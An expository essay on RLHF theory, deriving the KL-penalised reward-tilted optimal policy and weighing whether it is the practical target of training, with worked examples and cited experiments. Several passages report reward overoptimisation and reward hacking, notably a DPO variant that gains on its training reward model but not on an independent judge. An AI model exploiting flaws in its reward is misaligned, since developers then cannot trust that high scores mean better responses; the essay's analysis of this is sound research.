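# Is the reward-tilted optimal policy the practical target of RLHF?

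## How RLHF learns a reward and trains against it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses, and a second model learns from those comparisons to give any response a numerical score, called its reward. Further training then shifts the language model towards responses that score well, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes this sequence as the standard framework for aligning large language models with human values. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is the best-known early example.

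The final step, training against the reward under a penalty, has an exact solution. For any fixed reward function, the optimal policy is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This holds even when the reward function is a bad one. Developers don't have the function that scores responses as people would, so they use an estimate fitted to a limited number of comparisons. As Liu and colleagues note, training selects a policy for its score on this proxy, while the true target is a utility that remains unknown.

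If the target for a developer is the exact solution for the estimated reward, a training run that stops short of it has failed to that extent, and a stronger optimiser is always better. If the target is something else, stopping short can be the better choice, and a stronger optimiser can do harm.

### From comparisons to a learned reward

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing actions is called a policy. The model is a policy that, given a prompt x, produces the response y with probability π(y|x). Developers usually take a model pretrained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of good responses written by people. The result is the reference policy, π_ref. Later training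 starts from π_ref, and the penalty measures how far the trained policy is from it.

The next step is to collect human judgements of the responses. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labellers to pick the best of four responses rather than score each one, because they had found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used pairs, which became the usual format. Their dataset holds 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries came from the reference policy, the policy in training, the people who wrote the posts, and baseline models.

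To turn choices into scores, RLHF borrows a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring response a to response b depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change it, and we can't determine the constant from comparisons. The constant doesn't affect later training either, because the choice between responses to one prompt also depends only on gaps.

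Fitting the reward means choosing the function that makes the recorded choices most probable, the method of maximum likelihood:

r̂ = the r that maximises Σ log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response)),

with the sum running over all comparisons in the data. A small case shows how much the answer can depend on a few votes. Suppose ten people compare the same two responses and seven choose a. The likelihood is highest when σ equals 0.7, which means a reward gap of 0.85. With eight votes for a, the gap would be 1.39. With all ten, no finite gap is large enough.

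Datasets seldom contain that many votes on one pair (Ziegler and colleagues gave only 5% of their questions to five labellers, to check agreement), so developers have to pool evidence across prompts and responses, which they do with a neural network. They take a language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and train the whole network on the comparisons. The finished reward model, r̂, returns a score for any text, including responses quite unlike any that a person has compared.

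### Training against the reward, with a penalty

Policy training looks for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible, on average over prompts:

E[r̂(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E is the average over responses y drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of moving. For a single prompt the divergence is

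KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

summed over all responses, with natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B, and a reference policy that gives each a probability of one half. A policy that gives A 80% and B 20% has a divergence of 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or 0.19 nats. A policy that always answers A is at 0.69 nats.

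If the reference policy is split evenly between two responses, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats. Real language models have an enormous number of possible responses, most of them very improbable, so the divergence can grow much larger. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats in one experiment. A policy would reach 8 nats if it produced only responses from a set that the reference policy produces about once in 3,000 samples, and kept their relative frequencies the same. The divergence is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference policy.

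Suppose the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0. Each policy's penalised score then depends on β as follows.

| Policy (A / B) | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Score, β = 0.1 | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.61 | −1.13 |
| 100% / 0% | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.31 | −5.93 |

Of these policies, the one that always answers A is best when β is 0.1, the 80/20 policy is best when β is 1, and the unchanged reference policy is best when β is 10. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the reference policy.

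In the training program the penalty takes the form of a deduction from each sampled response's score:

R(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π_θ is the policy in training and θ stands for the network's parameters. Averaging the log ratio over the policy's own responses gives back the KL divergence. The usual algorithm in early systems was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that did better than expected. It limits the size of each update so that the policy changes gradually, and it solves the penalised problem only approximately.

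Ziegler and colleagues applied this objective to pretrained language models in 2019, crediting the KL constraint to Jaques and colleagues and the use of human comparisons to Christiano and colleagues. Stiennon and colleagues kept the same form and gave two purposes for the KL term. It acts as an entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to explore and deters it from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. It also keeps the policy's outputs from becoming too different from those in the reward model's training data. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), gives a narrower reason, "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model", which occurs when a higher learned reward no longer means a better response.

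These reasons for the KL penalty all concern the training process or flaws in the reward. Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to define part of the task. In their experiments on continuing a story in a given style, labellers judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. How to interpret the exact solution therefore depends on why the penalty is there. The trade-off that β sets describes the designers' goal if staying near the reference is part of what they want, but if the penalty is there because r̂ is unreliable, β is a safety margin, and they would presumably choose a different value with a better reward model.

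The RLHF objective sometimes includes a third term besides the reward and the KL penalty. The main InstructGPT models were also trained on the original pretraining text, weighted by γ, and the formula that solves the two-term problem does not solve that version.

### Three policies to keep apart

Much of the confusion about what RLHF aims at comes from using one name for several policies. With β and π_ref fixed, the true reward r*, which scores responses as the people whose judgement matters would, defines the true-reward tilt:

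π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r*(x, y) / β).

Putting the learned reward into the same formula gives the learned-reward tilt:

π̂(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y) / β).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The constant is chosen so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. The trained policy, π_θ, is the network saved when the training run ends.

Notation in the literature does not always distinguish the optimal policy under the learned reward r̂ from the optimal policy under r*, the reward that reflects human standards. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes π_r for the optimal policy, which makes its dependence on the reward visible. When Liu and colleagues derive the formula, they write π* for the optimal policy under whatever reward r is in the objective, and in the pipeline they describe, r is the learned reward. A reader who takes π* to mean the best policy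 by human standards has replaced r̂ with r* without noticing.

The distance between π* and π̂ comes from errors in the reward, which more or better comparisons can reduce but more policy training cannot. The distance between π̂ and π_θ comes from imperfect optimisation. The number of updates is limited, the network may be unable to represent the exact solution, and sampling is noisy. Ziegler and colleagues saw this noise directly when runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference, although the objective has a single optimum. For some experiments, they instead adjusted β during the run to keep the divergence near a chosen value. Bringing π_θ closer to π̂ does not necessarily bring it closer to π*, and whether it usually does is an empirical question.

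### Why experiments use a gold reward

No experiment on people's preferences can compute π*, because no one observes r*. People reveal which of two responses they prefer, on a limited number of pairs, and they disagree with one another. When Ziegler and colleagues labelled four-way comparisons themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. On the sentiment task, they agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored their labellers much more closely. On pairs, where guessing would give 50%, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%).

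Those figures also bear on whose reward r* is. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) defines r* as the unknown reward behind the annotator's choices, a common convention that simplifies proofs. Stiennon and colleagues took the researchers' own judgement of a summary as the standard and hired labellers to reproduce it. A reward model could therefore fit the labellers perfectly and still fail to capture what the designers intended.

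Developers do ask people to judge finished policies, but tracking how true quality changes during training is much harder, because neighbouring points differ only slightly and each needs many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a fixed "gold" reward model. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold model could then score any policy at any stage of training without further human labels.

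Ziegler and colleagues used an earlier version of this idea in their "mock sentiment" task, where a classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced the human labeller. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, training against a learned reward did nearly as well as training directly on the classifier's score. Because they knew the reward, they could also compute the optimal policy and compare their trained policies with it, which is impossible with human labels.

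The set-up is still in use at larger scale. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. (They also call the unobserved human reward "gold", which can mislead.) Gao and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one, so their labels contained no disagreement. Aouad and colleagues ran some experiments with noisy labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. These labels are closer to human data, but their noise follows exactly the pattern that the fitting method assumes.

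A gold reward model is a neural network fitted to preference comparisons, and it has errors of its own. Experiments that use one measure how far a proxy diverges from the model that labelled its data. If the gold model and its proxies share a weakness, such as a bias toward long answers, a policy can exploit it and the gold score will go up.

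## The optimal policy for a fixed reward function

The true-reward tilt and the learned-reward tilt are one formula with different rewards put into it, so a single derivation covers both. Take one prompt x, a reward function r and a KL coefficient β greater than zero. Each policy π then has the score

J_r(π) = Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))],

with the sum running over all responses y. This is the mean reward minus β times the KL divergence, written as a single sum. The policy with the highest score is the tilted policy

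π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Z(x), the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to one. It equals the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy. Dividing the formula for a response a by the formula for a response b removes it:

π_r(a|x) / π_r(b|x) = (π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x)) × exp((r(x, a) − r(x, b)) / β).

Tilting therefore multiplies the reference policy's odds by a factor that depends only on the reward gap. A gap of β multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a gap of 5β by about 148.

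### Where the exponential comes from

Suppose a policy is already optimal, and move a tiny amount of probability from one response to another. The score can't rise, whichever way the probability moves, so an extra bit of probability must be worth the same on every response. Differentiating J_r with respect to π(y|x) gives that marginal value:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − β.

Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to π(y|x) equal to a constant and solving for π(y|x) gives π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) times another constant, which must be 1/Z(x) for the probabilities to sum to one. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's answers as it generates them, derives the formula this way, using a Lagrange multiplier for the sum-to-one condition.

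Because of the logarithm in the KL penalty, the marginal value of adding probability to a response falls as its probability rises above the reference value, so the optimal policy doesn't put all its probability on the best response. The marginal value also grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the optimal policy never gives zero probability to a response that the reference policy can produce, however bad the response is.

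### The proof

The marginal argument finds a candidate. An identity then proves that the candidate beats every other policy, and gives the exact shortfall of each. Start by taking logarithms in the formula for π_r and solving for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Now replace r in the score with the right-hand side:

J_r(π) = Σ π(y|x) [β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))].

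The two logarithms that contain π_ref combine into β log(π_r(y|x) / π(y|x)), and π_ref drops out. The term β log Z(x) is the same for every response, so averaging it over π leaves it unchanged. What remains is

J_r(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r).

Only the last term depends on π, so maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the divergence from π_r. The maximum penalised reward is β log Z(x).

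It remains to show that the divergence is never negative, and is zero only when π and π_r are the same. For any positive number t, log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π_r(y|x)/π(y|x) and averaging over π turns the left side into −KL(π ‖ π_r). The right side becomes the total probability that π_r gives to the responses π can produce, minus one, which is at most zero. Equality holds only if the ratio is 1 on every response π can produce. Those responses then have a total probability of one under π_r, so π_r gives all other responses zero probability. The two policies are therefore the same, and the maximiser is unique.

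*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) gives the proof in this form and extends it to many prompts. The full objective averages the scores for single prompts, and a policy can choose its distribution for each prompt separately, so the best policy overall uses the tilted distribution for each prompt.

### An example with the true reward

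Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and we know their true rewards, which we usually don't. The reference policy produces A with probability 0.60, B with 0.39 and C with 0.01. The rewards are 0 for A, 1 for B and −2 for C. B is the response people want, and C is a rare bad one.

With β = 1, the unnormalised weights are 0.60 × e⁰ = 0.600 for A, 0.39 × e¹ = 1.060 for B and 0.01 × e⁻² = 0.001 for C. They add up to Z = 1.661, and dividing by Z gives probabilities of about 0.361, 0.638 and 0.001. Mean true reward rises from 0.37 under the reference policy to about 0.636.

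We can check the identity on this example by comparing the tilted policy with two others.

| Policy | Mean true reward | KL from reference (nats) | Score at β = 1 | Shortfall from the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.370 | 0 | 0.370 | 0.138 |
| Tilted | 0.636 | 0.129 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Always B | 1.000 | 0.942 | 0.058 | 0.449 |

The tilted policy gets the best score, log Z = 0.508. Every other policy falls short of that by its divergence from the tilted policy. Always answering B, for instance, falls short by −log 0.638 = 0.449 nats. That policy has the highest true reward, but even with a perfect reward function it scores below the tilted policy, because the objective subtracts a penalty of 0.942 for its divergence from the reference policy.

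### What the proof assumes

The reward must be one fixed function throughout. If developers retrain the reward model partway through, the optimum moves.

The expectations in J_r must be exact sums over every response, but a training program estimates them from a sample. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so nobody can add up Z directly. Aouad and colleagues, who call tilting an "idealized form" of RL with a KL penalty, approximated it by drawing 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and reweighting them by the exponentiated learned reward. A response with a reference probability of one in a million has less than a 1% chance of appearing among those 8,192, however high its reward.

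The proof also allows π to be any distribution over responses, but a network with parameters θ can represent only some of them. The identity still holds for each of these, so the best is whichever has the smallest KL(π_θ ‖ π_r), and several may tie.

The tilted policy is harder to represent than its short formula suggests, because the formula reweights whole responses and a language model produces tokens one at a time. At each step, the model has to multiply the reference probability of each candidate token by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference policy might continue from it, then renormalise. Tomihari and Sato examined the case where the reward is the model's own log-probability for the response. In that case, lowering the sampling temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately, gives a different policy from the tilt, and the difference depends on how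 widely the possible continuations spread. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, worked out a simple model in which each token depends only on the one before it and the reward is a sum over neighbouring pairs. Even there, the tilted policy's rule for the next token changes with the position in the response.

Finally, Z must be finite. This is guaranteed if the reward has an upper bound, or if the vocabulary is finite, response length is capped and every reward is finite. If neither condition holds, the problem may have no solution. Suppose the reference policy produces a response of length k with probability 1/2^k, the reward is k, and β is 1. The terms of Z are then (e/2)^k, which grow with k, and policies that favour ever longer responses can reach arbitrarily high scores.

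*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) states the identity with the added condition that π gives no probability to responses the reference policy cannot produce, since any other policy has an infinite penalty. In the paper's simplest case, the reference policy mixes two kinds of behaviour with no outputs in common, and all outputs of the same kind have the same reward. The tilt then changes only the proportions of the mixture. If the reference policy gives one kind zero probability, the optimal policy does too, for any finite reward.

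Nothing on this list requires r to be accurate. The proof uses r only as a number assigned to each response, so it holds even if those numbers are wrong. If a learned reward overrated C in the example, the same calculation would raise the probability of C, and the resulting policy would still be optimal for that reward.

Every policy π that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference policy is optimal for some reward. If the reward is r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), then Z is 1 and the tilted policy is π itself. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan use this construction to design a reward whose optimal policy is a mixture they chose beforehand. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) writes the reward in terms of the policy in the same way, which lets it train a policy without a separate reward model.

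The theorem applies even to a reward that contains no human judgement. Tomihari and Sato used a model's own log-probability as the reward, which makes the tilted policy the reference policy raised to the power 1 + 1/β and renormalised. They sampled approximately from this policy with a power of four (β = 1/3) on 500 competition mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model trained on mathematics, accuracy rose from 51% to 71%. For a network with random weights, the average log-probability per token rose from −13.4 to −12.4, but accuracy stayed at zero. The same formula describes the optimum in both cases, but it improved accuracy only for the trained model because that model's more probable responses were also more often correct.

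### Limits and irrelevant constants

As β grows, r/β shrinks towards zero for every response, so the exponential factors approach 1 and the tilted policy approaches the reference policy. As β falls towards zero, any reward gap multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by a factor that grows without limit, so all the probability ends up on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference policy can produce. If several responses tie for the top, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. At exactly β = 0, the solution is not unique when there is a tie, because any split among the top responses has the same mean reward.

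In the three-response example, the tilted policy moves between these limits as follows.

| β | A | B | C | Mean true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0.370 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.577 | 0.415 | 0.008 | 0.399 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.361 | 0.638 | 0.001 | 0.636 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 0.172 | 0.828 | under 0.001 | 0.828 | 0.407 |
| Near 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.942 |

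Lowering β always raises the mean of r, the reward in the objective, unless all responses score the same. The rate of increase with respect to 1/β is the variance of r under the current tilted policy. The last column of rewards in the table rises steadily because r is the true reward here. With a different r, lowering β would still raise the mean of r but might not raise the true reward.

The constant that comparisons leave undetermined doesn't affect the optimal policy. Adding c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies each response's weight and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), which cancels.

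### From a penalty to a budget

Some researchers limit the divergence instead of penalizing it. They look for the policy with the highest mean reward among those with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ K nats. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the solution is again a tilted policy, with β set so that the divergence equals K.

If the tilted policy for some β has a divergence of exactly K, no other policy within a budget of K can have a higher mean reward. Such a policy would have no larger a penalty, so its penalised score would also be higher, which contradicts the proof above. In the example, a budget of 0.129 nats therefore gives the same policy as β = 1. Budgets above 0.942 nats have no matching β, because always answering B already gets the highest possible reward and a larger budget can't increase it.

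The tilted policies thus achieve the highest mean reward possible at each divergence, and β is the slope of the curve they trace. A small increase in the allowed divergence raises the mean reward by about one unit per nat at β = 1, and by about 0.1 units per nat at β = 0.1.

Although the two forms are equivalent, they are less interchangeable in practice. Doubling every reward changes the optimal policy if β is fixed, but not if the budget is fixed. With one β for all prompts, the tilted policy moves far from the reference on prompts where it can gain a lot of reward and doesn't move on prompts where all responses score the same. This corresponds to a budget on the average divergence over prompts. Yang and colleagues instead give each prompt the same budget, which generally requires a different β for each.

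They also show that if a policy stays within the budget and its mean reward is within ε of the maximum, its divergence from the tilted policy is at most ε/β. For a policy that loses 0.01 of reward, this bound is 0.01 nats at β = 1 and 0.1 nats at β = 0.1. With a weak penalty, quite different policies can therefore have almost the same mean reward.

Yang and colleagues use this bound to study best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. This method involves no training and doesn't use the tilt, but for long responses, with n set to e^K, it comes close to the tilted policy with budget K if tokens are independent and the reward adds up over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to their model in which each token depends on the one before. They prove that the divergence between the two policies divided by the length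 of the response goes to zero, but the total divergence can still grow. For a single draw from a continuous distribution, they find that the two policies are identical only if rewards under the reference policy have an upper limit with an exponential tail below it. There is no reason to expect real reward models to produce that distribution, so in practice best-of-n at most approximates the tilt.

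Recent theoretical papers still start from the tilted policy. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) assume that training against any reward produces exactly the tilted policy for that reward, which they call a simplification. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the formula for this policy as a generalised form of Bayes' rule and applies it to rewards from both human preferences and automatic checks of correctness. It notes that PPO and related algorithms optimise objectives that only approximate the one the formula solves.

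## What it means to call that policy the target

Researchers use "target" for the tilted policy. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call it the "reward-tilted target". *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) presents the identity from the previous section as a proof that RL with a KL penalty minimises the divergence from policy to target. In both papers, the target is the policy that scores highest on the objective. But people also use "target" for the policy that training is moving towards and for the policy that somebody wants, and the three meanings can refer to three different policies.

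The maximiser is the policy that scores highest on the formula the developers wrote down. The endpoint is the policy that training approaches, which depends on the formula, the optimiser, the network and the length of the run. The goal is the policy that the developers would pick from all possible policies. When π̂ is the maximiser, a run can stop well short of it and produce a model that the developers prefer to π̂.

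### The argument for "yes"

The case for calling π̂ the target in every sense needs four premises.

| Premise | Sense of "target" it supports | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training maximises r̂ minus a KL penalty | Maximiser | The training code and its settings |
| π̂ is the only policy that maximises this quantity | Maximiser | A proof |
| Training comes close to π̂ | Endpoint | Measurements of how far π_θ is from π̂ |
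| π̂ is the policy the developers want | Goal | People's judgements of responses from π̂, and what developers do when those judgements disagree with r̂ |

The premise about the objective is true of the standard recipe. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training describes the RL step as maximising the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The premise is false of the main InstructGPT models, whose objective had a third term, and of any run that sets β to zero. The proof in the previous section shows that the maximiser is unique for a fixed reward and a finite Z. So π̂ is the target of standard RLHF in the sense that it maximises the objective, and I don't think anyone disputes this.

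It is hard to check how close training gets to π̂, because the exact shortfall depends on log Z, which nobody can compute by direct summation. The network may also be unable to represent π̂. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example with bigram models, in which each token depends only on the one before. With a strong reward term, nearly all outputs passed the validity check but their variety collapsed, and the trained policy ended up further from the desired distribution than other bigram models. The later section on what training reaches covers how close large language models get.

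Facts about optimisation don't bear on the premise that developers want π̂. That premise assumes that r̂ is close enough to r*, that β is set where the developers would want it, and that the reference policy is worth staying near. If any of these assumptions is false, close agreement between π_θ and π̂ becomes a drawback. The KL penalty alone can't guarantee a good result, since *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed (very large errors are too common), some policies can reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model.

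### The reference policy as a prior

The best-known defence of the tilted policy as a worthwhile target is *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022). Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability for each possibility before the evidence comes in. It multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood, the chance of seeing the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Korbak et al. treat π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and the tilted policy as the posterior.

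To make this literal, they take a reward that is never positive and define an event O that occurs with probability exp(r(x, y)) when the response is y. For example, r could be the logarithm of the probability that a response is inoffensive, and O the event that it is. Bayes' rule then gives

p(y | O) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x),

which is the tilted policy with β = 1. Here Z is the chance that a random response from the reference policy is inoffensive. Suppose the reference policy gives three kinds of reply to an angry customer.

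| Reply | Probability under the reference | Chance that it is inoffensive | Probability under the tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Blunt | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Insulting | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Z is 0.785. The last column is what we'd get by sampling many replies from the reference policy, having a reliable judge discard the offensive ones, and counting the rest.

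RLHF is then a way to approximate this posterior. The identity in the previous section implies that raising the penalised reward brings a policy closer to the tilted policy, which here is the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference. When they can't compute a posterior, they search a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to it. On this account the KL penalty needs no separate justification, because it follows from Bayes' rule.

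Korbak and colleagues also argue that the penalty is needed even when the reward is perfect. Without it, all the probability goes to the top-scoring responses, as it does when β approaches zero. They call this distribution collapse, and neither more exploration nor a more accurate reward prevents it. They would not want a model that gives only the top response, even if that response were truly the best. They cite earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which models lost fluency and diversity. They add that methods which minimise a divergence without being equivalent to RL do about as well as RLHF, and infer that RLHF works because it minimises a divergence, not because it pursues reward.

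I find the collapse argument convincing against maximising reward alone, but it doesn't show that the tilted policy has to be the alternative. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces collapse to the expected-reward objective, but treats the KL term as something developers have to tune to counteract it. Its remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, which leads to a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. A KL term can still keep that policy near the reference, but it is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

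One can also argue that the policy should collapse onto a single answer. A person who asks for the product of 17 and 23 wants 391 every time. Where variety does matter, developers could reward it directly, for instance by scoring ten answers as a set. On this view, staying close to the reference policy is a temporary fix for an incomplete reward. Korbak and colleagues partly agree, noting in a footnote that in translation or summarisation one might care only about the single best output. But they reply that a full distribution lets us measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

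Much of this disagreement depends on how good the reward can get. If developers can eventually write down everything they care about, the reference policy is needed only until then. Otherwise, the human knowledge and habits in its text are worth keeping for their own sake, and staying close to it means the reward model only has to be accurate on text similar to what the reference policy produces.

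### Fitting the posterior on purpose

The Bayesian reading splits alignment into modelling, which means choosing the distribution that describes the desired behaviour, and inference, which means finding a way to sample from it. Either can fail while the other succeeds. Developers can also change the distribution while keeping the inference method. To ban curse words entirely, for example, they could give zero probability to every text that contains one and keep the relative probabilities of all other texts.

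Some researchers have built training methods on this reading. *SuperHF* (2023) describes RLHF as a Bayesian update on the evidence that the model is optimal for the reward. Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIn*, define the target as the distribution of the reference policy's responses given that the response is good. They prove that under the Bradley–Terry model this posterior is the same tilted policy that is PPO's target. Their method draws 32 responses to a prompt and computes each one's share of the 32 responses' total probability, under both the posterior and the current policy. It raises a response's probability if the posterior share is larger and lowers it if the posterior share is smaller, so the updates stop when the shares match.

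They tested the method on a dialogue dataset, counting how often a model's response beat the dataset's reference answer. The judges were the reward model that had guided training and Mixtral-8x7B, a separate language model. The comparison includes ordinary DPO, trained on human choices, and DPO-sft, trained on the reward model's ranking of the reference policy's samples.

| Method | Wins according to the training reward model | Wins according to Mixtral |
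|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.6% | 67.0% |
| DPO-sft | 87.4% | 66.7% |
| BRAIn | 95.4% | 74.4% |

When Pandey and colleagues removed the normalisation from the subtracted term, BRAIn's score fell from 95.4% to 59.1%. Both runs used the same posterior, so the drop was purely a failure of inference.

BRAIn did best according to both judges, which is good evidence that aiming directly at the posterior can work well. But the rows for DPO and DPO-sft count against treating the learned reward as the goal. DPO-sft gained 33 percentage points on the training reward but nothing according to Mixtral. Pandey and colleagues read this as a sign of reward hacking, where the model exploits flaws in the reward, and they had added the second judge to detect it. So although they set out to fit π̂, they evidently didn't regard a high r̂ as proof of success.

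### Every estimator optimises an estimate

A statistician might find this worry odd. Someone who fits a regression line cares about errors on new cases, but she can't minimise errors she hasn't seen, so she minimises the errors on a sample. Nobody says she aimed at the wrong line, because with enough data her answer comes out close to the one she wanted. In the same way, π̂ is the natural estimate of π*.

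Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a version of this defence precise in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. They fit the reward by maximum likelihood and use the tilted policy for that reward, with no allowance for uncertainty. They prove that this policy's penalised score, measured with the true reward, comes within ε of the best possible once the number of comparisons exceeds a bound proportional to 1/ε. Earlier methods got the same rate for Bradley–Terry preferences by using pessimism, or scoring responses by a low plausible estimate of their reward.

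The guarantee requires the true reward to be one of a finite list of candidate functions and all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The data must also cover the reference policy, meaning that it contains the kinds of response that policy produces, in sufficient proportion. Covering the reference policy is enough because, with rewards in that range, tilting can multiply a response's probability by at most exp(1/β), so a response that is rare under the reference policy stays fairly rare.

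How reassuring this is depends heavily on β. The largest possible multiplier is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The bound on the number of comparisons contains the factor (6/β) exp(2/β + 1), so lowering β from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the bound by more than 600 million. Fewer comparisons might well be enough in practice, but with a weak penalty the theorem is not very informative. Wu and colleagues' simulations used β = 1 and only six possible responses. In that setting, using the estimate unchanged did almost as well as methods that add a bonus for uncertain responses.

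The defence extends to cases with little data. Because the penalised score is linear in the reward, if a developer is unsure which of several reward functions is the true one, a policy's expected penalised score equals its score under the average of those functions, weighted by how plausible she finds each. The best policy on her current evidence is therefore the tilted policy for that average reward. If r̂ were that average, π̂ would be the right choice given what she knows, provided her goal is to maximise the penalised true reward.

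Maximum likelihood doesn't produce that average, though. In the earlier example, all ten people preferred response a to response b, so no finite reward gap is the best fit. As the fitted gap grows, the tilted policy removes b almost completely. A developer who initially considered every preference probability from 0 to 1 equally likely would get an average gap of about 2.9, which at β = 1 multiplies the odds in favour of a by about 19. Real reward models share information across many prompts and have other limits on extreme scores, but the usual fitting method doesn't ensure that r̂ is the average this argument needs.

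### A posterior is only as good as its likelihood

Bayes' rule has the same limitation. Suppose the classifier in the angry customer example misses sarcasm and gives the insulting replies a 90% chance of being inoffensive when the true figure is 10%. The rule then lowers the probability of insulting replies only from 0.20 to 0.19. The posterior is calculated correctly, but from wrong evidence. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of modelling, which better inference can't repair.

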